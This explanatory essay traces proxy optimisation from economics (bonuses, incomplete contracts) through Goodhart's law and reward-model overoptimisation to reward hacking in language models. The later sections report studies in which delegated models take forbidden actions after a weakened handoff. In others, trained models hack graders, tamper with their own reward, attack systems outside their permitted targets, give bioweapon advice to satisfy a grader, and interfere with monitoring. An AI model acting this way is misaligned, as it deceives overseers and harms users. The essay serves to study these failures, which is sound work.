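A small bonus helps, but a bonus of £6 is already worse than none, because the worker takes half an hour from quality for every hour he adds to output. The best bonus is about £2.10. At that point, another hour of output is worth about £11.70 to the employer and the lost half-hour of quality costs about £9.60, a difference equal to the bonus. Someone who looked only at output would see the £12 bonus triple it.

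Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for workers who find an hour on one task exactly as tiring as an hour on another. Their example is a builder renovating a house, whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on detail, so he spends no time on detail. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this helps explain why home renovation contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can check quality more easily, often do.

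Employers can also deal with the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another, or by restricting what a worker does. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe such constraints as substitutes for incentives, and expect employers to constrain workers most where performance is hard to measure. On this account, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to attend to personal business during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to the employer's work.

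The fixed wage works because the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how the client wants him to divide it. A planner that maximises a score has no such willingness, so removing the score for output without replacing it gives the planner no reason to produce quality instead. The model's problem with strong incentives therefore applies to machines too, but its simplest remedy, the fixed wage, does not. Designers are left with separating tasks and restricting actions.

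Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply another idea from economics and law, the incomplete contract, which does not specify what to do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything. People can still work under them because laws, customs and shared expectations supply the missing terms. A joiner knows that he should not cut through a gas pipe to fit a staircase, even if his contract doesn't mention it. A reward function is incomplete in the same way, but a machine that maximises it has nothing to fill the gaps with. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can draw on the same laws, customs and expectations that people use.

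### Whether limits survive delegation between language models

Language models could in principle fill some of these gaps, since they were trained on a great deal of text about what people expect. Developers now build systems in which one language model, often called the orchestrator, divides a task and writes instructions for other models. Each model often receives only those instructions, so a limit on the whole task affects its work only if the orchestrator includes it.

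Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In a typical task, someone asks the system to send a document to an outside company, but the security team has not approved it. One model reviewed the full case and identified the missing approval every time. A second model then received a handoff and chose an action without seeing the full policy. The researchers varied how the handoff presented the limit.

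| Form of handoff | Handoffs that weakened the limit | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of the limit | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Limit absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next model to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary passed through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Weakened handoffs often still mentioned the missing approval. In one example, the handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up a deadline. The second model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

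The researchers deliberately produced these forms of handoff in invented office tasks, so the percentages do not measure how often limits disappear in the systems that companies use. But the results show that a model can fully understand a limit and still fail to pass it on as a limit.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened, and tried two remedies. With neither, the second model chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The figure fell to zero when they restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the name of whoever could approve the action and a safe alternative. It fell to 1.6% when they left the handoffs unchanged but told the second model to check for authorisation before acting. This check is a form of outer constraint, since it works even though the handoff is wrong. But it protects only the model that performs it, and any other model that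 reads the same handoff will still get a weakened limit.

Information can also be lost when there is no pressure to ignore it. In the main system that Srivastava and colleagues tested, an orchestrator gave written instructions to a second agent that wrote the code. In about 10% of builds, the instructions lacked the exact names of the input and output fields. The strongest models did not have this problem, which suggests that better models will make some losses rarer.

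*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for longer chains. If each handoff loses a share *ε* of what remains of the original intent, then *k* handoffs lose 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With a loss of 3% each time, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The formula shows how small losses accumulate, but it assumes that every handoff is equally lossy. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, whether a handoff lost none of the limits or nearly all of them depended on its form.

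Designers can reduce the losses by having the main agent pass on constraints and relevant context along with the subgoal, as in *RobotUse* (2026). There, the sub-agent returns control when it finishes or when it finds that the subgoal or a constraint needs rethinking, and it reports why. This is a practical way to make a subgoal point back to the main goal. The sub-agent does not need to know the whole goal, provided it can recognise when its own part no longer makes sense.

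A sub-agent can receive its permissions separately from its instructions. Under the rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, sub-agents normally inherit the tools and access rights of the agent that starts them, but their instructions must be self-contained. A sub-agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, however badly the orchestrator words its request. A wish such as "don't annoy the customer" has no corresponding permission, so the sub-agent learns of it only if the orchestrator writes it down.

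Delegation does not always make a system less careful. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models hazardous tasks. Compared with a single model acting alone, delegation under pressure to finish increased the share of tasks carried out in full for four models and reduced it for two.

### Where design gives way to search

Demski and Garrabrant are hopeful about fully designed subsystems, and about subgoals that an AI sets explicitly, provided the designer already knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate goals reliably. Meeting that condition is much of the difficulty. In the bonus example, the employer chose the measure and knew that quality mattered, but a generous bonus still did harm.

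Even so, designed subsystems have an advantage, because people know where the subgoal is and can change it. Sun and colleagues repaired their handoffs by adding a few lines of text. Nobody could change the Sokoban player's preference for short routes that way, because it isn't written explicitly anywhere in the network.

Engineers also routinely cope with imperfect subgoals. Nostalgebraist, a commenter on *Subsystem Alignment*, described a machine-learning model at his work that only chose which items to show a user. He argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman system replaced it, because the output was so limited. David Manheim replied that the designer still can't pass on the full objective, however clever or simple the subsystem is. Both points are correct, since the subgoal is still a proxy but the narrow output limits the damage it can do. However, narrow outputs suit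 only some jobs, and a sub-agent that negotiates contracts or writes software needs more freedom.

People rarely design every part of a modern AI system. People wrote the planner's search, but training produced its estimates. In a group of language models, people choose the roles and permissions, but training determines how each model interprets its instructions. This may be one reason why, in Sun and colleagues' experiment, summaries that passed through several stages led to about half as many forbidden actions as handoffs that left approval to the next model, even though the summaries weakened the limit more often.

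Demski and Garrabrant warn that a designer who searches through possible staircases for the best one, instead of giving the stair-builder a goal, may still face the problem if the search can find optimisers. A list of staircase shapes contains none, but a large space of computer programs that design staircases may contain many. As with trained networks, the highest-scoring program may have an objective of its own.

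## What stronger optimisation does to a proxy

A basketball coach who has to choose among strangers, and knows only their heights, should pick tall ones. Height correlates with basketball ability, so he will usually get a better team than if he chose at random. But if he had searched the whole world for the tallest person in the late 1930s, he would have found Robert Wadlow, who grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The proxy is the same in both cases, and it fails in the second only because the coach searched harder.

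The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong for the coach's case, because height worked well as a target until he pursued it too far.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal *G* and a measure *M*. In its simplest setting, someone accepts only options whose *M* is above a threshold, and optimises harder by raising the threshold.

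Regressional Goodhart is the effect already seen in planners, whose chosen plans turn out worse on average than their estimates. The measure contains an error, so that *M* = *G* + error. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, then

expected *G* = *M* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of the error)

With equal variances, a player who scores 2 on the measure is worth 1 on average. The coach should expect the highest scorer to be worth less than his score, but should still take him, because the expected value of *G* rises with *M*.

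Demski and Garrabrant add that someone who knows how the errors arise can sometimes make a better choice. Suppose the true values lie close to zero, with a variance of 1, and the measure is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. An option that measures 10.4 is then almost certainly worth 0.4, and one that measures −8.5 is almost certainly worth 1.5, so the second is the better choice.

In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A coach who bought his players thick-soled shoes to make them taller would be making the same mistake. The problem can also arise when someone starts with an accurate model. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses such a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but if he builds enough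 of them in one place, they slow the wind and the model no longer holds there.

Wadlow is a case of extremal Goodhart, where strong selection reaches options unlike any in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Sometimes the proxy was always a simplification, like a straight line that fits the middle of a curve. In other cases the relationship changes. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, even if it predicted the effects of a breeze well. Weak optimisation may not reveal the failure, because it stays within the familiar range.

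Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals, such as players who lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An optimiser's own search can also produce the adversary, as a search through programs that design staircases might.

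Demski and Garrabrant say these forms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. Regressional error is present whenever anyone selects on an inexact measure. Adversaries come last partly because they have a reason to behave well until testing is over, and partly because only a powerful search will produce one by itself. The order is less reliable where the adversaries are people who already exist, since the cobra breeders needed only a reward. Still, it means a proxy can pass every test under weak optimisation and fail under strong optimisation.

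### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions strong optimisation of an incomplete proxy must do harm. In their model, a person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the things the person cares about:

- The world has *L* attributes, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them.
- The attributes share limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible.
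- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest value it can take.
- The robot's proxy rises with each of *J* attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps moving through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it for ever if there is no highest value.

A gardener has 10 litres of water and gives *a* litres to her tomatoes and *b* litres to her beans. Each extra litre helps a bed less than the one before, so we can model her utility as √*a* + √*b*. She tells a robot to maximise the water that reaches the tomatoes.

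| Tomatoes (*a*) | Beans (*b*) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the robot helps, because the tomato bed is the drier one. Past the halfway point, each litre it moves would have done more good in the bed it came from, and moving the last litre does the most harm. If the gardener had watched only the first three litres move, she would have concluded that her proxy was good.

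The robot stops only when there is nothing left to take from the beans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by taking a little more from it to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

This need not be a disaster. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. The theorem requires the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* to be compact, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If that holds for every *u*, then a low enough floor on any omitted attribute guarantees that the robot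 ends at *u* or below. The argument has three steps:

1. Among the feasible states worth at least *u*, compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts, provided the floor is low enough to allow it.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least *u*, so the states with the highest scores are all worth less than *u*.

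The argument does not depend on how the robot optimises or which attributes the person picks for the proxy. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

How far utility can fall depends on how low the quantities left out of the proxy can go. In the garden, utility cannot fall below 3.16, because no bed can receive less than no water. Suppose a household divides £10,000 between spending *a* and savings *b*, both in thousands of pounds, and its utility is 2 − e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, utility is 1.86. An adviser whose proxy counts only spending will run the savings down to zero, where utility is 1.00. If the bank allows an overdraft of £3,000, the adviser will use all of it too, and utility will drop to −18.1.

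Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, giving a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts attention towards those two, utility can rise to 20, with all four values at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach 0. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

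### Limiting the impact or updating the proxy

One remedy in the same paper is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the attributes it includes the way the person would when the others are fixed. This works only if there are resources to spare. In the garden, the robot can't give the tomatoes more water while holding the beans at 8 litres. If the gardener had 3 unused litres, the robot could raise the tomatoes from 2 litres to 5 and her utility from 4.24 to 5.06. The remedy is hard to apply in practice because the omitted attributes are probably numerous and partly unknown, and a robot can't easily avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

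The other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone does not protect against a sufficiently wasteful robot, which might pour away all the beans' water to give the tomatoes one more drop. Against the worst possible robot, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the attributes the proxy omits only what it needs for those the proxy includes.

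With an efficient robot, the person should build the proxy from the attributes that currently raise utility most for a given use of resources. By Theorem 3, any improvement in such a proxy is a real improvement close enough to the current state. The gardener starts by counting tomatoes because they are drier. If she checks after every litre, she stops the robot at 5 litres each. If the robot moves 7 litres between checks, she first looks when the tomatoes have 9 litres and the beans have 1, and her utility is already lower than at the start. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

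Combining the remedies gives the best result. At each check, the person includes in the proxy the attributes that matter most and least, and the robot holds all the others still. Suppose a third bed brings the total water to 15 litres, and the beds start with 1, 4 and 10 litres. The robot first evens out the driest and wettest beds, giving 5.5, 4 and 5.5. It then does the same with whichever beds are now driest and wettest, and the amounts gradually approach 5 litres each, the best possible division.

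These remedies do not require a person to state everything she wants. The gardener does not need to know the formula for her utility, but she does need to see which bed is drier at the moment. If the proxy omits an attribute because nobody has noticed that it matters, checking will not help until someone notices, and by then the attribute may have fallen to its minimum.

### When strong optimisation does no harm

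Some incomplete proxies are safe under any amount of optimisation. If the gardener cared only about the total weight of her crop, and a litre produced the same weight in either bed, her utility would be *a* + *b*. Every division of 10 litres would then be equally good, and counting only tomatoes would not reduce her utility. The compactness condition fails here because, mathematically, one attribute can fall without limit while the other rises to compensate. It is also safe to omit an attribute that does not compete with the counted ones, such as basil that grows under the tomatoes and gets water whenever they do.

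Errors in the proxy are harmless if they do not change the ranking of the options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option, so the best option still scores highest.

Errors that do affect the ranking cause only limited damage if they are small everywhere. Suppose no score is wrong by more than 1 point. The option with the highest score may be overrated by 1, and the best option may be underrated by 1, so the choice can be at most 2 points worse than the best. This holds however strong the search is, but only if the limit on errors applies to every option the search can reach, including the strangest. If some errors have no limit, the damage depends largely on how common large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are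 normally distributed. When extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, however, it finds a negative relationship between the measure and the goal among the very highest scores.

Most learned proxies are accurate on familiar cases and untested on the rest, so theory alone cannot settle how they will behave under stronger optimisation, and their behaviour has to be measured. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among a language model's answers. That work allows for task performance to improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover as selection gets stronger.

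### Measuring the rise and fall

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers in place of those people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised for such a score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the study treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

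They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they generated *n* answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model itself to give answers that score higher. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of output probabilities that is zero when they are identical. For best-of-*n*, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

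With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The gold score of the original model counts as zero. The coefficient *α* describes the early gain and *β* the later loss, and each method has its own values for them. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). For reinforcement learning it peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1. To show the shape, here is the best-of-*n* curve with the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2:

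| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The proxy score would keep rising all the way down the table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

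As reward models grew, *β* shrank smoothly, so the peak was higher and the decline came later. For best-of-*n*, halving *β* with *α* fixed doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that larger models are no better at exploiting a proxy.

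Regressional Goodhart with normal errors would not by itself make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

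The experiment also leaves out the difference between the labels and what people really want. A gold reward model stands in for human labellers, who can themselves prefer an answer that only looks right. With human labels, the curve for what people really want could therefore turn down earlier than the curve for agreement with the labels.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty charges the language model for moving away from the original, so that training maximises the proxy score minus *λ* times the KL divergence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows why the strength of the penalty matters. A model can give three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one only 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a score for some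 irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the worst answer has this feature, and scores 1 for it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one on top. With perfect training, the results are:

| Penalty (*λ*) | Share of best answer | Share of worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
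| 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

With a strong penalty, the model can stop giving the mediocre answer while the bad answer stays as rare as it was at the start. If the penalty is weak, the bad answer becomes the most common one, because the reward remains wrong at every value of *λ*.

Gao and colleagues found much the same in their reinforcement learning experiments. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so every run followed the same curve. The penalty made the model settle earlier on that curve, as stopping the training early would have done. At a given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold scores. The researchers caution that this result could be especially sensitive to their training settings.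 Their training algorithm also already limited how far the model could change in one step, which seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

A KL penalty is therefore an outer constraint, since it limits the damage from a wrong reward without anyone knowing what is wrong with it. But someone has to decide how strong to make the penalty. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold scores, whereas a company that has only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising. KL divergence also isn't a universal measure of how hard a system has optimised. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to achieve the same gain, and a small, targeted change to a model can alter its behaviour greatly with only a small increase in KL.

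### Newer models and methods

Many developers now train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also describes overoptimisation as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished answers.

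The survey adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar pattern from their curve. If the coefficients stay the same and the total distance *d* is divided equally among *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is *βd* log *k* higher than with a single round. The formula suggests that updating the proxy works, but that each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of rounds, from one to two, then to four, then to eight.

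How much optimisation a reward model can bear also depends on the amount of data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

where:

- *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among possible answers.
- *K* is the KL divergence allowed.
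- *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The logarithm comes from how the expected maximum of a sample grows with the sample's size. The tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100, but not by much. If heights are normally distributed, the tallest person's expected lead over the average grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers, so at best it can identify the best of those, which limits the expected improvement over an average answer. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%. Allowing a KL divergence much above log(*pM*) cannot raise the limit further, and it gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

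Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, built on Qwen3 models. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 57.1% for growth proportional to *M*. Growth proportional to log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square-root curve fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

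In practice, more data of the same kind allows only a little more safe optimisation. But the evidence comes from selecting or reweighting finished answers. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against their proxies, and they list this and the use of human preferences as future work. Their results are therefore little evidence of where the peak would lie for a large model after long reinforcement learning.

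In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping the robot at 5 litres does in the garden. They argue that this applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The claim depends heavily on the objective being fixed, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also did harm with a fixed proxy but became useful when a person could keep changing it.

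## How language models come to pursue the grader

Gao and colleagues trained their language models against a network that imitated human judgement. For programming and similar tasks, developers often use an automatic grader instead, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code and checks the results. Passing the tests is still a proxy for writing code that works. If the tests try ten inputs, a program that stores the ten expected answers will pass, although it is useless for any other input.

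Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. A developer who notices the stored answers can throw the program away, but the reward has already changed the model that wrote it. The model may have learned only to store answers, or it may have learned to look for whatever its grader will accept, an aim it could carry into other tasks.

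### How training spreads a shortcut

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its successful attempts. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at some programming tasks. The shortcut always passes the tests, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. 1,000 attempts will produce 10 successful shortcuts and 198 successful honest solutions, so shortcuts make up 4.8% of the successes. If training makes the model's next attempts resemble its successes, it will take the shortcut in 4.8% of them. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1/0.2, or five.

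| Rounds of training | Shortcuts if honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Shortcuts if honest attempts pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.3% |

Real training changes a model more gradually, and the model usually also gets better at honest solutions, which slows the spread. But the calculation shows why hard tasks are the dangerous ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions.

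### The goblins

A rewarded habit can spread without any sign that the model is trying to please a grader. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%.

The cause was a reward meant to encourage playful language. OpenAI had used it to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

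OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet during training the creatures became more common without it too, by nearly the same proportion. The company thinks the habit then fed on itself, as follows:

1. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins.
2. The model mentioned goblins more often.
3. Some of its answers became examples for later training.
4. Those examples made goblins more likely still.

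OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also had to add an instruction about goblins to its coding tool.

The habit of mentioning goblins, which nobody had asked for, continued after the personality that produced it was gone. But a model that mentions goblins when no reward is at stake has picked up a manner of speaking and is not seeking reward.

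### What a model might learn from hacking

Shortcuts in programming tasks could leave a similarly narrow habit, or they could change the model more deeply. Researchers have proposed roughly three outcomes:

| What the model learns | A new task with a visible grader | A conversation with no grader | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular tricks | Hacks if a familiar trick fits | Behaves as before | Keeps using its tricks |
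| To satisfy the grader | Looks for whatever the grader will accept | Has no grader to satisfy, so may behave as before | Becomes more honest |
| A generally bad character | Hacks, and may do other harm | May deceive or give harmful advice | May stay dishonest |

Researchers call the last outcome emergent misalignment, because training on one kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that nobody trained. The outcomes can overlap. For instance, a model might try to satisfy graders in programming tasks but behave normally in conversation.

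### Where hacking led to worse behaviour

The broadest change came in an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model invented documents that described possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for real training. Once the model had learned to hack, it was far more likely, according to Rogero, to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which had been part of the coding tasks.

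The researchers then tried to repair the model by training it on human feedback about its conversations. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this removed the bad behaviour from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model had to carry out tasks with tools.

In 2026, another team at Anthropic trained a model as large as the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that the team knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which nobody had tried hard to prevent hacking. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked systems outside the permitted targets to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the system as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training,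 the model had never made an unauthorised attack.

Yet when a test had no clear grader, or when misbehaving could not earn a high score, the model appeared aligned. The team found no evidence that it tried to protect itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. These findings are much more consistent with pursuing the grader than with having a generally bad character.

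The good results are hard to interpret, though, because a model that pursues graders' approval has a strong incentive to behave well in any test it recognises. The Anthropic team found it very difficult to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong with the model.

### Hacking without severe misalignment

A third experiment, also from 2026, used reinforcement learning alone. The researchers trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, in a varied set of hackable coding environments, without giving them any documents about hacks. No single shortcut worked in every environment, so the models had to learn several kinds.

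Both models learned to hack and did so more often in environments they had not trained on. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But on six tests of broader misbehaviour from MacDiarmid and colleagues, both models scored close to zero before and after training, with one exception. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed a test of interference with a monitor, even before it learned to hack.

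The hacking was also uneven. The models hacked more mainly in programming tasks like those in training and where it was fairly obvious how the score worked, whereas a model with a general drive to earn reward should hack more wherever a score can be manipulated. In other environments they often tried the first exploit they thought of, then gave up. In one maze task, the model could have looked for the rule that set its reward and found a weakness in it. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the weakness successfully. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

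They also tried to provoke a worse outcome by telling a model during training that hacking was a terrible thing to do. They thought a model rewarded for hacking anyway might learn to see itself as bad. Hacking fell for a while and then returned, with almost no effect on the tests of broader misbehaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves like one trying to help its users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

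The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as facts. The documents did not describe how AI models respond to those preferences, so the model could not copy a described response. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. In one example, a model chose the style that users preferred because it thought graders would reward this.

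Changing the belief about the grader alone would not be enough either. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. The researchers made two copies of a model, gave them opposite beliefs and calculated

gap = *R*(grader wants A, users want B) − *R*(grader wants B, users want A)

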